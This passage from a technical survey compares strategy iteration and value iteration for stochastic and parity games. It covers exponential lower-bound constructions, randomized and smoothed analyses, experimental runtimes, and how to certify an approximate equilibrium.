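This needs a γ close to 1. With γ = 0.9 the gamble is worth only 4.46 from b, less than going to d0, because winning the prize takes a thousand attempts on average. In general, Max's shortfall is at most G/(1 − γ), where G is the largest available gain, so when every gain is small, a large improvement is possible only if 1 − γ is small.

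### Friedmann's binary counter

A row of d-states delays a good switch by about one iteration per state, which is far from exponential, so Friedmann made the row reusable. The 2009 paper calls it a deceleration lane. *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Latest Deterministic Strategy Iteration Algorithms* (Friedmann, 2011) gives the full construction and proof.

The games are parity games, in which every node has a number, nothing is random, and Max wins if the largest number that appears infinitely often is even. The game for an n-bit counter has 10n + 4 nodes. Each bit is a loop made of one Max node and one Min node. The bit is 1 if the Max node leads into the loop, and 0 otherwise.

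Here Min's replies hide a large gain, as the gamble did above. As long as Max's node leads elsewhere, Min's best reply in the loop is to hand the pebble straight back, so entering the loop looks only slightly better than Max's current choice. But if Max enters, going round the loop forever would mean that Max wins, so Min has to leave through an exit that is much better for Max. Strategy iteration does not account for this because it computes gains against Min's old reply.

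Fearnley states two conditions that are enough for such bits to act as a binary counter. A bit may become 1 only after all lower bits are 1, and when it becomes 1, all lower bits must return to 0. Friedmann's games meet both conditions.

While the counter holds a given number, each iteration extends the lane by one step, which gives the nodes of all unset bits a new best entrance. Bit i has edges to only the first 2i entrances, so the lowest unset bit runs out of new entrances first, and its node then switches into the loop.

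The exit of this loop becomes the most valuable place in the game, because the numbers on the nodes of a higher bit outweigh everything the lower bits can contribute. The lane leads to the bits through two roots, r and s, and the value of s reflects the new exit one iteration before the value of r does. During that iteration s is better than r, so every lane node switches to s at once, which destroys the lane. The nodes of all lower bits also leave their loops for the better route, which sets these bits to 0. Then the value of r reflects the exit too, and the lane starts to build again.

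Each increment takes at least four iterations, and Friedmann proves that strategy iteration needs at least 2ⁿ iterations on the game with 10n + 4 nodes when it starts from a specified strategy. With 304 nodes, that is more than a billion iterations. The games can be rewritten so that each node has only two outgoing edges and the number of nodes still grows linearly in n.

Standard translations extend the result to the other kinds of game. In a parity game with N nodes, a node with the number p gets the payoff (−N)ᵖ, so larger numbers outweigh smaller ones. The discount factor is 1 − 1/(4N³M), where M is the largest absolute value of any payoff. Friedmann proves that strategy iteration makes the same switches in the discounted game as in the parity game. With ten bits, the game has 104 nodes, the payoffs exceed 10²⁵⁰, and γ is within 10⁻²⁶⁰ of 1. The input is still short, because γ takes only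 about 900 binary digits to write. A further translation gives the same exponential bound for simple stochastic games.

Sven Schewe's rule also takes exponentially many iterations on some games, even though it considers all combinations of improving switches and picks the one with the best result after Min has replied. It would immediately find that closing a simple loop is worthwhile. Friedmann therefore replaced the single Max node of each loop with three, each with its own edges to the lane, so that in every iteration leaving the loop is better at one of them and no single iteration can close it. Schewe's rule takes at least 2ⁿ iterations on these games, which have 21n nodes.

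### One player and chance

Fearnley removed the opponent, replacing Min's replies with actions like the gamble above. For n bits, such an action succeeds with probability 1/((10n + 4)·2ⁿ) and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. The problem has no other chance moves. Under the all-at-once rule, strategy iteration again counts through all n-bit numbers, whether the player's objective is the undiscounted total or the average payoff per step. In 2012, Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers extended the exponential bound to discounted problems with γ in the input.

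Fearnley's problems are not hard in themselves. They are Markov decision processes, and linear programming solves those in polynomial time.

Both constructions use an opponent or chance, which the algorithm doesn't control, to hide good switches, so they don't cover deterministic problems with one player, where every action leads to a known state. In the worst known examples of such problems, the number of iterations grew with the square of the number of states, and Hansen and Zwick's 2010 version needed exponentially large payoffs. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gave examples with payoffs of polynomial size, on which the number of iterations grows almost linearly with the length of the input. These results for deterministic problems were all compatible with a polynomial bound.

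Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, showed that no such bound exists. On deterministic discounted problems with N states and at most two actions in each, the all-at-once rule can take at least e^(cN) iterations for some constant c > 0. Each problem has a description of length O(N²). The construction is again a binary counter. Two copies of the counter hold the same number, and auxiliary states detect whether all bits below a given one are 1. The route past a bit takes the same number of steps whether the bit is 0 or 1, so payoffs rather than delays decide every comparison.

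The count grows slowly at first. A counter with d bits takes 118d + 9 states, so each doubling of the count requires 118 more states. The counter reaches only 256 with 953 states but passes a billion with 3,549.

Smaller payoffs weaken the exponential lower bound but don't make it polynomial. The all-at-once rule can still take exp(Ω(N^(1/4))) iterations if the payoffs are whole numbers below 4N, and exp(Ω((N/log N)^(1/4))) iterations if they all lie between 0 and 88. For average payoffs, the exponential bound also holds in general, but the rule is strongly polynomial when the payoffs are small whole numbers.

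### Why Dantzig's rule does better with one player

Post and Ye proved in 2015 that Dantzig's rule needs only polynomially many iterations on the same deterministic one-player problems. Their bound, O(n³m² log² n), doesn't depend on γ.

In a deterministic problem, a fixed strategy always ends up going round some loop. Let G be the largest gain on offer, so that no state falls short of its value by more than G/(1 − γ). Suppose the switch with gain G closes a new loop of ℓ steps. Max then collects G again on every lap, and the total from that state rises by

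G·(1 + γ^ℓ + γ^(2ℓ) + …) = G/(1 − γ^ℓ) ≥ G/(n·(1 − γ)),

because 1 − γ^ℓ is at most ℓ(1 − γ) and ℓ is at most n. A single switch thus removes at least 1/n of the largest possible shortfall, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) has cancelled. Post and Ye also showed that unless the algorithm stops, it closes a new loop within O(n²m log n) iterations.

The all-at-once rule has no such guarantee, because it picks the best action for each state assuming that the actions at all other states stay the same. Zhong and Ye call the resulting loss the price of algorithmic anarchy.

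With two players, the argument still works if Min cannot interfere with Max's loops. Mei, Sun and Ye (2026), in *The Simple Strategy-Iteration Method is Strongly Polynomial*, call a deterministic game a forward game if every loop contains only one player's actions. Chess and Go can be put in this form if a forbidden repetition ends the game. However close γ is to 1, strategy iteration with Dantzig's rule and full best replies by Min solves every forward game with O(n⁶m⁴ log⁴ n) switches in total, which is the square of Post and Ye's bound. This holds even if we don't know that the game is a forward game. If we do know, we can divide the states into groups that play never returns to after leaving, solve the last group first and work backwards, which takes O(n³m² log² n) switches.

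### Loops that the opponent cancels

Mei's *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (October 2026) showed what goes wrong when the players share loops. Its smallest example has ten states and γ = 0.99. The version below reverses the signs so that Max is the player who switches.

Max owns a1, a2 and a3, and Min owns every other state. Max chooses between the first-level gates p1 and q1 at a1, and between the second-level gates p2 and q2 at a2. At a gate, Min either moves forward or returns to the state Max chose from. Moving forward leads from p1 to a2, from q1 to b2, from p2 to a3 and from q2 to b3. Max loses 1 when Min moves forward from a first-level gate and 4 from a second-level gate. If Min returns instead, Max receives 2 at the first level and 1 at the second. Min moves from b1 to a2 or b2, and from b2 to a3 or b3, with no payoff. Max receives 16 when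 play moves from b3 to a3, and nothing more happens at a3.

Max's best plan is p1 and then q2, which leads to the 16. Starting from p1 and p2, Dantzig's rule takes three switches to find it:

| Iteration | Gates | Total from a1 | Total from a2 | Gain of the other gate at a1 | Gain of the other gate at a2 | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p1, p2 | −4.87 | −3.96 | 2.08 | 1.07 | a1 to q1 |
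| 2 | q1, p2 | −0.99 | −3.96 | −3.88 | 1.07 | a2 to q2 |
| 3 | q1, q2 | −0.99 | 11.72 | 2.00 | −15.68 | a1 to p1 |
| 4 | p1, q2 | 10.50 | 11.72 | −11.49 | −15.68 | none |

In iteration 1, switching to q2 would raise the total from a2 by 15.68, but its gain is only 1.07. Min currently sends play back from q2 because a2 is worth so little to Max at that point, so the gain is almost entirely the payment for being sent back. Max switches to q2 in iteration 2, and a2 and q2 would now form a loop in which Max collects 1 on every lap if Min kept sending play back. With one player, this loop would last and bring the large improvement that Post and Ye's proof relies on. Here, Min breaks the loop by letting play through.

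The payments for being sent back halve from each level to the next, so Dantzig's rule always corrects the lowest level where Max has the wrong gate. Every correction at a higher level reverses which gate is right at all the levels below, so the algorithm has to go through those levels again. In the example, a1 switches to q1 and later back to p1.

For every h ≥ 2, Mei's game with h levels has 4h + 2 states and 8h + 2 actions, and Dantzig's rule takes 2ʰ − 1 iterations from the specified start. Level i switches 2^(h−i) times. With h = 20, the rule takes 1,048,575 iterations on 82 states, with γ within 10⁻¹⁸ of 1. If every payment must be −1, 0 or 1, a version with about h⁵ states takes the same number of iterations, which still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states.

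The all-at-once rule solves these games in at most h rounds of switches. Each of Max's states has only one alternative, and the right gate at a level depends only on the levels above it. The top level is therefore right after the first round and never changes again, the next is right after at most two rounds, and so on down. For h = 20, this means at most 20 rounds instead of about a million. By contrast, on Zhong and Ye's problems Dantzig's rule takes polynomially many iterations and the all-at-once rule takes exponentially many.

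### Trying out every switch

Modified simplex strategy iteration might seem to avoid Mei's trap, because it judges each switch by the totals after Min's new reply. Qiao and Yao (2026), in *A Common Exponential Lower Bound for Dantzig and Modified Simplex*, show that it doesn't help in the worst case. Their deterministic games have 12k + 12 states, and from a specified start the algorithm makes exactly

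2·(2^(k+1) − k − 2)

switches. This holds for Dantzig's rule, for modified simplex, and for any procedure that chooses between them at every step, whatever its reasons for choosing and however it breaks ties. With k = 20, the game has 252 states and the algorithm makes 4,194,260 switches. The games contain two copies of each state of a binary counter, and every switch of the counter forces a switch in one copy and then in the other.

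Qiao and Yao also have a simpler family for Dantzig's rule alone, with 6k + 6 states and 2^(k+1) − k − 2 switches. The difficulty of these games has little to do with their values. As in Mei's games, Min can send play back at the gates. Deleting these return actions doesn't change the total that any fixed strategy of Max guarantees from any original state, but it does change the gains, and Dantzig's rule then needs only k switches.

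Dantzig's rule needs at most about n/(1 − γ) switches to halve the summed shortfall. With H = 1/(1 − γ), this family includes games with only about log H states on which halving the shortfall takes at least on the order of H/log H switches, while the upper bound for that many states is on the order of H·log H. So the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the upper bound is not a weakness of the proof.

An algorithm that exploits the structure of these games can solve them with a number of arithmetic operations proportional to N + M, the number of states plus the number of actions. This is possible because each group of states that play can return to contains at most three states, and Min has at most one way to stay inside it.

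### Each bound belongs to a switching rule

With the right choice of improving switches, strategy iteration can always reach an optimal strategy in at most as many iterations as Max has states. Friedmann proves this for parity games, and the same argument works with discounting. Let σ* be an optimal strategy for Max, and suppose the current strategy σ is not optimal. In the smaller game where Max may use only the actions of σ and σ*, σ is not optimal either, so it has an improving switch, which must be to an action of σ*. A rule that makes all improving switches to actions of σ* therefore changes at least one state to its σ* action in every iteration and never changes it back.

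Nobody can use this rule without already knowing σ*. But its existence means that a lower bound for one rule always leaves open the possibility that an undiscovered rule is fast. Schewe's rule picks the best available combination of switches in each iteration. This does not guarantee few iterations, because the best next strategy need not lie on the shortest route.

| Switching rule | Games | Iterations from a specified start | Source |
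|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Two players, 10n + 4 nodes | At least 2ⁿ | Friedmann |
| Best combination of switches | Two players, 21n nodes | At least 2ⁿ | Friedmann |
| All at once | One player with chance, n bits | Exponential in n | Fearnley |
| All at once | One player without chance, N states | exp(Ω(N)) | Zhong and Ye |
| Dantzig's rule | Two players without chance, 4h + 2 states | Exactly 2ʰ − 1 | Mei |
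| Any mix of Dantzig's rule and modified simplex | Two players without chance, 12k + 12 states | Exactly 2·(2^(k+1) − k − 2) | Qiao and Yao |

Researchers have found hard games for other rules too. *An exponential lower bound for Cunningham's rule* (Avis and Friedmann, 2013) covers a rule that goes through the actions in a fixed cyclic order and makes the next improving switch it meets. The game is again a binary counter, and one increment takes several switches. The method in *Symmetric Strategy Improvement* (2015) uses best replies to restrict which improving switches are allowed. Van Dijk and colleagues later found games on which this method also takes exponentially many iterations.

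### Random switching

A binary counter works because its designer knows which switch the rule will make next. Choosing switches at random makes them harder to predict, and gives the best known bounds for strategy iteration when γ may be arbitrarily close to 1.

*Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, 2026) describes the simplest such method. It starts with any strategy for Max, picks at random an action that the strategy doesn't use, and deletes it from the game. It then solves the smaller game by the same method. If the deleted action wouldn't improve the resulting strategy, that strategy is optimal for the whole game. Otherwise Max switches to the deleted action, and the method restarts on the whole game from the improved strategy.

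The benefit of the random choice is easiest to see if each of Max's n states has two actions. Let σ be the starting strategy. Deleting the unused action of a state forces Max to keep σ's action there, and the recursion finds the best strategy under this restriction. We can rank the n states by how good this restricted optimum is, measured by the sum of its totals from all states of the game. Suppose the random choice picks the i-th lowest state in this ranking, and switching to its deleted action is an improvement. Every later strategy is then better than the restricted optimum for this state and for each of the i − 1 states ranked below it, so it must use the action that σ does not use in all i of these states.

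All ranks are equally likely, so the expected number f(n) of switches satisfies

f(n) ≤ f(n − 1) + 1 + (1/n)·(f(0) + f(1) + … + f(n − 1)), with f(0) = 0.

For 100 states this gives about 28 million switches, while Max has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) strategies. In general f(n) is at most e^(2√n), a bound called subexponential because the exponent grows more slowly than n. The bound holds for every game and every γ, and the expectation is only over the algorithm's random choices.

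The idea comes from linear programming, where Gil Kalai and, independently, Matoušek, Sharir and Welzl found randomized versions of the simplex method in 1992. Ludwig applied it to games with two actions per state in 1995 and obtained a bound of e^(O(√n)). Björklund and Vorobyov extended it to any number of actions. Their bound is e^(O(√(n·ln(m/√n)))), where n and m are now the numbers of Max's states and actions only. Hansen and Zwick improved this to e^(O(√(n·ln(m/n)))) in 2015, with a much more complicated algorithm.

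Zwick proved in July 2026 that the simple method already achieves the better bound. The older analysis treated a game like a general problem with constraints, while Zwick's uses the fact that each action belongs to one state and each strategy uses exactly one action per state. As a result, some switches also reduce the number of states that still matter. If m is a fixed multiple of n, the exponent drops from order √(n·ln n) to order √n.

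No polynomial bound is known for random rules. In 2014, Friedmann, Hansen and Zwick published games that are hard for a closely related random rule. The polynomial-time algorithms of 2026 for turn-based stochastic games search for the fixed point of the Bellman operator and don't use strategy iteration.

### Small random changes to the payoffs

Like strategy iteration, the simplex method was puzzling because it was fast in practice although most of its natural variants took exponential time in the worst case. In 2004, Spielman and Teng explained this with smoothed analysis, which measures the running time after an adversary chooses the worst possible input and small random noise changes its numbers. If that time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in one over the size of the noise, the bad inputs are isolated cases that become easy when their numbers change slightly.

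The hard games above look like such cases. The largest of Friedmann's payoffs for ten bits exceeds 10²⁵⁰. Once the payoffs are rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, most are so small that even tiny noise outweighs them.

Proving this for games took several attempts. A 2011 paper claimed a polynomial bound but was retracted. In 2024, Loff and Skomra proved one for deterministic games on ergodic graphs, where the players cannot each confine play to a separate region of their own. They removed this restriction in October 2026 in *Smoothed Analysis of Policy Iteration and Value Iteration*. They take any deterministic game with n states and payoffs between −1 and 1, and add independent normally distributed noise with standard deviation ρ to every payoff. With high probability, a variant of strategy iteration then solves the game in time polynomial in n and 1/ρ.

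Their proof shows why the discount factor stops mattering. In a game with average payoffs, the optimal strategies are also optimal for every discount factor above some threshold. In the worst case, this threshold is exponentially close to 1, because two strategies can be almost equally good. Noise makes such near-ties unlikely, and 1 minus the threshold is then at least one over a polynomial. If a discounted game's γ is below the threshold, 1/(1 − γ) is polynomial, so the ordinary bounds for strategy iteration are also polynomial. If γ is above the threshold, the game has the same optimal strategies as one with γ near the threshold.

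In the same month, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) independently proved a stronger guarantee in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*. Their algorithm restarts strategy iteration with the discount factors 1 − e⁻¹, 1 − e⁻² and so on. It also works on every deterministic game graph, and its expected running time is polynomial regardless of the original game's γ.

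The difference between the two guarantees matters because the noise is drawn only once and cannot be redrawn after a bad result. Suppose an algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps on a fraction 2^(−n/2) of all noise values and is fast on the rest. It can satisfy a high-probability guarantee, which allows the time to grow polynomially with one over the probability of failure, but its expected time is still at least 2^(n/2).

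Loff and Skomra also prove a smoothed polynomial bound for three new versions of value iteration for average payoffs. Without discounting, the Bellman operator may not bring two lists of values closer together, so these versions average each new list with an earlier one. One version uses the previous list, and another uses the starting list. The third and fastest also runs ordinary undiscounted value iteration to separate the regions with different values.

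These results assume noise on every payoff. This is plausible when payoffs are measured or estimated, but not when the rules of the game fix them exactly, as in a board game that gives a payoff only for winning.

They also don't extend to strategy iteration on games with chance moves. As Asadi and colleagues point out, Christ and Yannakakis proved in 2023 that the smoothed running time of policy iteration on Markov decision processes is more than polynomial. This result also applies to turn-based stochastic games, which include Markov decision processes as a special case. Like Fearnley's result, it concerns only policy iteration.

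## Strategy iteration and value iteration compared

Iteration counts alone don't determine running time, because one iteration of strategy iteration can cost more than a whole run of value iteration. The main differences are these:

| | Value iteration | Strategy iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Work in one round | One pass over all transitions, at most n·m multiplications | A one-player problem, which takes at least one system of n linear equations, plus one pass |
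| Rounds to reach a given accuracy | About ln(E/ε)/(1 − γ), where E is the starting error | No more than value iteration |
| Exact answer | Needs an extra step, such as a test of the greedy pair | Has it when it stops |
| Effect of longer input numbers | More rounds for an exact answer | No effect on the bound for a fixed γ |

For example, suppose a game has 1,000 states (n = 1,000) with two actions each (m = 2,000), and payoffs between 0 and 1. Each player owns half of the states, and every action can lead to any state.

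### The cost of a round

In this game, a round of value iteration takes 2 million multiplications. Strategy iteration needs a similar pass to look for better actions, but first it has to find Min's best reply, which means solving at least one system of 1,000 equations. Gaussian elimination solves a system of n equations in about n³/3 multiplications, which is 333 million here, or as many as about 167 rounds of value iteration.

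At γ = 0.9, value iteration starting from zero needs at most 88 rounds to bring every value within 0.001 of the correct one, about half the work of solving one linear system. At γ = 0.99 it needs at most 1,146 rounds, as much work as solving seven systems, and at γ = 0.999 at most 13,809 rounds, or 83 systems. If strategy iteration solved ten systems in its whole run, it would take less work than value iteration when γ is above about 0.993.

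Most large games are sparse, meaning each action leads to only a few states, and this favours value iteration. With five next states per action, a round takes 10,000 multiplications, and solving an ordinary linear system takes as much work as 33,000 rounds. Special solvers can skip many of the zeros in the matrix, but elimination tends to replace zeros with other numbers. For half a million states, the full matrix would take 2 terabytes. Software for large games therefore often solves the linear equations by repeated updates, a form of value iteration run inside strategy iteration.

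The gap is also wide when Min may choose each transition probability from an interval. One round of value iteration still takes on the order of m·n operations, because sorting the states by value once is enough to find Min's best choice for every action. For fixed γ, Zhong and Ye bound one iteration of strategy iteration on such problems by the order of n⁴ + m·n operations. The n⁴ term arises because their bound allows for solving on the order of n linear systems to find each best reply.

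### Why the bound for strategy iteration is so much larger

The bounds for the example game seem to contradict the fact that strategy iteration needs no more rounds than value iteration:

| Discount factor | Rounds to reach accuracy 0.001, either method | Strategy iteration to the exact answer, Hansen and colleagues' bound without its constant | Strategy iteration to the exact answer, A·R |
|---|---|---|---|
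| 0.9 | 88 | 184,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.99 | 1,146 | 2.3 million | 229,500 |
| 0.999 | 13,809 | 27.6 million | 3.45 million |

In the last column, A = 500 is the number of actions that each of Max's strategies leaves unused, and R is the time until the worst action disappears permanently.

The 88 rounds and the 184,000 iterations come from almost the same formula. Value iteration's count contains the logarithm of E/ε, which is 10/0.001 = 10,000. The bound of Hansen and colleagues contains the logarithm of n/(1 − γ), which is 1,000/0.1, also 10,000. That leaves the factor m: 2,000 times 92 is 184,000. (The 92 replaces the 88 because the formula uses 1/(1 − γ) instead of the slightly smaller 1/ln(1/γ).)

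The factor m comes from requiring an exact answer. After 88 iterations, Max's strategy may still contain wrong actions, but together they reduce the value from any state by at most 0.001, so anyone satisfied with that accuracy can stop there. Strategy iteration continues until no wrong actions remain, and the proof guarantees only that each stretch of iterations permanently eliminates one action.

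All the later iterations therefore deal with differences below 0.001. The error shrinks by at least a tenth each time, so if the algorithm took 11,000 iterations at γ = 0.9, the error near the end would be about 10⁻⁵⁰². A game that needed close to that many iterations would have to have some 500 wrong actions, each causing about a tenth as much error as the one before. Games with ordinary payoffs are unlikely to have this structure.

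After those 88 rounds, value iteration also gives each player a greedy strategy within 0.001 of optimal, provided all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The stopping test based on the largest and smallest change in a round guarantees this.

### Exact answers and long numbers

If the payoffs in the example have three decimal places and the probabilities have two, value iteration at γ = 0.9 needs about 72,000 rounds before its greedy pair is certain to be optimal. Each additional decimal place in the payoffs and probabilities adds about 22,000 rounds. Strategy iteration's bound stays at 11,000 iterations regardless of the number of decimal places.

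In total work, though, value iteration has the better guarantee for input numbers of any ordinary length. Counting the inner loop, the proven bound for strategy iteration is 121 million linear systems, which take as much work as 20 billion rounds of value iteration. The input numbers would need more than 900,000 decimals before value iteration's bound exceeded that. Real runs of strategy iteration solve far fewer systems than the bound allows, so this calculation is a better comparison of the proofs than of the algorithms. It does show that being strongly polynomial matters for very long numbers but doesn't make an algorithm fast on short ones.

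An exact computation also has to handle long numbers. In the example, the values can be fractions whose denominators have about 3,300 digits, while double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16. Strategy iteration run in double precision can misjudge a gain smaller than its rounding error, so it loses the theoretical guarantee of an exact result.

### What each method relies on

Value iteration converges because the Bellman operator shrinks distances between value functions. Strategy iteration also requires that raising the value of one state never lowers the value of another. This always holds in a game because probabilities aren't negative.

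Chatterjee and colleagues studied equations that resemble those of a game but may have negative coefficients. Such equations arise, for example, in verifying neural networks. They give a small system with three maximum operations on which strategy iteration cycles forever through three strategies. The computed value of the first unknown goes from 0.286 to 0.212 to 0.049 and back to 0.286, while the true value is 0.269. Value iteration converges on this system. The proof replaces every coefficient with its absolute value and assumes that the resulting system decays to zero whatever choices are made. After a suitable rescaling, the operator then shrinks distances over every n rounds.

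Value iteration can also cycle if the original system must decay to zero but the version with absolute values need not. A slower method that changes one choice at a time in a fixed order still finds the answer, but its worst-case bound is the total number of strategy pairs.

### The 2022 experiments

The most direct test of the two methods on games is by Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of algorithms for simple stochastic games*. They ran 23 variants of three kinds of algorithm on 34 undiscounted games with 19 to 480,464 states. Most of the games came from realistic case studies, such as robots moving on a grid, and the rest were designed to be difficult. Each run was limited to 15 minutes on a 3.6 GHz server with 64 GB of memory.

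The value iteration variants included the version with a lower and an upper list, which used deflating to keep the upper list from getting stuck and stopped at an accuracy of 10⁻⁶. Strategy iteration started from a strategy that is certain to end play, because without discounting the algorithm can otherwise settle on a wrong answer. The program found this strategy by searching backwards from the target and the traps, choosing in each state an action that may lead one step closer to them.

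The third kind, quadratic programming, goes back to Condon. It treats the values as unknowns and requires each value to be at least the worth of every action in Max's states, and at most the worth of every action in Min's. For a state with actions a and b, it adds the term

(v(s) − worth of a) · (v(s) − worth of b)

to a sum that the solver minimises. No term can be negative, and the sum is zero exactly when every state's value equals the worth of one of its actions. Condon's version requires a game that is certain to end. One can force this by adding a tiny chance of stopping, but for 27 states the chance already has to be smaller than double precision can handle. Křetínský and colleagues avoided this by adding constraints for each group of states in which play can circulate forever. The number of constraints can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

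Strategy iteration solved 31 of the 34 games and value iteration with two lists solved 30. The quadratic program solved 19 with the best solver, and Condon's original version solved 3. A variant that allows products of more than two factors solved 26. These are some of the running times in seconds, where a dash means that the run did not finish:

| Game | States | Value iteration | Strategy iteration | Quadratic programming |
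|---|---|---|---|---|
| mdsm1 | 62,245 | 5 | 5 | – |
| two_inv | 172,240 | 13 | 38 | – |
| HW10_1 | 400,000 | 10 | 11 | 98 |
| AV15_1 | 480,464 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| AV15_2 | 480,464 | – | 797 | – |
| AV15_3 | 480,464 | – | 529 | – |
| MulMec_e3 | 3,002 | 151 | 56 | 4 |
| BigMec_e4 | 20,003 | 226 | – | – |
| hm_30 | 61 | – | – | under 1 |

A problem's size was a poor guide to its difficulty. The three AV15 problems have the same number of states, but one took a second or two and the others took several minutes or ran out of time. Both of the main methods failed on hm_30, which has 61 states.

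The structure of the game mattered more. BigMec_e4 contains two chains of 10,000 states each, with no loops of chance moves along them, and value iteration passes information down such chains efficiently. MulMec_e3 is a sequence of 1,000 small groups of states in which play can circulate. The value iteration in the table deflated only every 100 rounds. Deflating in every round cut the time on MulMec_e3 to 36 seconds but raised it on BigMec_e4 to 856 seconds.

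Strategy iteration's exactness helped most clearly when the program split a game into parts that play can't return to after leaving, and solved the last part first. This cut strategy iteration's time on MulMec_e3 from 56 seconds to 3, and on two_inv from 38 to 11. Value iteration with the same splitting failed on MulMec at every size. Its answer for each part was off by up to 10⁻⁶, and the errors accumulated because each part built on the previous answer. By the 15th part, its progress per round was smaller than machine precision. However, splitting made strategy iteration run out of time on AV15_2 and AV15_3.

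The experiment didn't test pure strategy iteration, because PRISM, the underlying software, evaluated each pair of strategies by value iteration instead of solving the linear equations. This is why strategy iteration failed on hm_30, a game in which nobody has a choice. Solving that game only requires solving one system of 61 equations, but PRISM's updates converge extremely slowly on it. The game's very small probabilities also make it hard for the solvers used for quadratic programming, and the quadratic program returned a wrong answer when the chains had one more state.

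Křetínský and colleagues report times but no iteration counts. On mdsm1 and HW10_1, strategy iteration took about as long as value iteration, even though it ran a form of value iteration inside each iteration. This suggests that it needed only a few iterations on these games, far fewer than the worst-case bounds allow.

The two main methods used similar amounts of memory. Both needed about 80 MB on the smallest game and between 1 and 1.5 GB on the largest ones, where quadratic programming took up to 9.5 GB.

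The ranking depends on which games are in the test. Křetínský and colleagues point out that adding more versions of hm would have made every kind of value iteration look worse. Ordinary value iteration without an upper list finished on all 34 games, but its answers on three of them were off by more than 0.1.

### Newer measurements

Value iteration has improved since then. *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (2025) reports running times for six versions of it on simple stochastic games, at an accuracy of 10⁻⁶ and with a ten-minute limit on a laptop.

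The paper's own method replaces deflating with a search for routes to the target. An action's width is the average of the current upper estimates at its next states, and a route is as wide as its narrowest action. The new estimate for a state is the width of the widest route that Max can get despite Min's choices, assuming every random outcome is the one Max would choose. Max can't keep an estimate high by staying within a group of states, because a route counts only if it reaches the target. In the earlier example, where Max can stay put or take a fair coin flip, the only route goes through the coin flip, so the estimate drops to 1/2.

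The other versions in the table are value iteration with deflating, the tool PET2, optimistic value iteration and sound value iteration. PET2 also uses deflating but examines only part of the game. Optimistic value iteration raises its lower list slightly and tests whether the result is a valid upper bound. Times are again in seconds:

| Game | Deflating | PET2 | Optimistic | Sound | Widest path |
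|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMec, 10,000 | – | 18.7 | 33.0 | – | 35.3 |
| ManyMecs, 10,000 | – | 112.9 | – | – | 201.6 |
| avoid, 15×15, "find" | 208.4 | 19.1 | 127.3 | 117.4 | 67.0 |
| hallway human, 10×10 | 11.7 | 10.2 | 11.7 | 11.9 | – |
| ECchain, 10,000 | – | – | 64.7 | 393.3 | 22.7 |

ManyMecs with 10,000 groups appears to be the game that Křetínský and colleagues called MulMec_e4. None of their 23 variants solved it in 15 minutes, but PET2 solved it in under two minutes. The "avoid" problems also seem to be in the same family as the AV problems, where strategy iteration had its clearest wins in 2022. PET2 took 28 seconds or less on both versions of the 15×15 grid.

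No method was best on every game. The widest-path method failed on the 10×10 hallway game, which four others solved in about 12 seconds or less. It did best on ECchain, a family of games the paper introduces because the lower list converges slowly on them. PET2 was the fastest on many games. According to an analysis the paper cites, much of this speed comes from engineering, such as exploring only part of the game and using more memory to save time. The implementation can therefore affect running time as much as the algorithm does.

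The 2025 test did not include strategy iteration. Its results weaken the case for strategy iteration on the games where it was ahead in 2022, but a current implementation might also be faster than the 2022 one.

### When each method is the better choice

Different fields prefer different methods. Hansen and colleagues called Howard's policy iteration the preferred practical method for one-player problems. In model checking, *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* reports that PRISM and Storm use variants of value iteration by default, and that linear programming often performs worse once there are more than a few thousand states. The difference makes sense given the computation each method requires, as described above, since model-checking problems are often large and sparse.

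Value iteration is the better choice when an approximate answer is enough and the discount factor isn't too close to 1. It suits games with many states and few next states per action, and games where information travels along chains without going round loops of chance moves. It still needs a stopping rule with a proven error bound.

Strategy iteration is better when the answer must be exact, or when two choices are nearly equal and it matters which one is right. It is also better when the discount factor is close to 1 and the game is small enough to solve its linear equations directly, because a direct solution doesn't slow down when play stays in loops of chance moves for a long time. It also suits games made of many parts in sequence, since each part gets exact values from the next. Without discounting, the starting strategy must be certain to end play.

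A program can also combine the two by running value iteration for a while and then starting strategy iteration from the greedy strategy for the resulting values. In the 2022 experiments this warm start usually gave only small speed-ups, but it takes little extra computation.

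## Approximate equilibrium solvers

Strategy iteration runs until neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Many users would accept a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than some small ε. Several kinds of solver find such a pair with less work, or without knowing the game's transition probabilities. Users can check how good the pair is, whichever solver produced it.

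### Certifying an ε-equilibrium

A pair of strategies, σ for Max and τ for Min, gives a total v(s) from each state s. Let w(s) be the total that σ guarantees Max, found by computing Min's best reply to σ, and let u(s) be the most Max can get against τ, found by computing Max's best reply to τ. By deviating alone, Max can gain at most u(s) − v(s) and Min at most v(s) − w(s). The largest of these gains over all states is the smallest ε for which the pair is an ε-equilibrium. Finding this ε requires solving two one-player problems but not knowing the game's values, which always lie between w and u.

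In the running example, the pair (a1, b2) has totals of 10 and 12.18. Max's a1 guarantees 10 and 12, and Min's b2 holds Max to 13.66 and 15.17. Max can therefore gain 3.66 from state 1 or 2.99 from state 2, while Min can gain only 0.18, from state 2. The pair is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 3.66 and for nothing smaller. The other pairs work the same way:

| Pair | Max's strategy guarantees | Min's strategy holds Max to | Smallest ε |
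|---|---|---|---|
| (a1, b1) | 10 and 12 | 14.21 and 15.79 | 4.21 |
| (a1, b2) | 10 and 12 | 13.66 and 15.17 | 3.66 |
| (a2, b1) | 13.66 and 15.17 | 14.21 and 15.79 | 0.62 |
| (a2, b2) | 13.66 and 15.17 | 13.66 and 15.17 | 0 |

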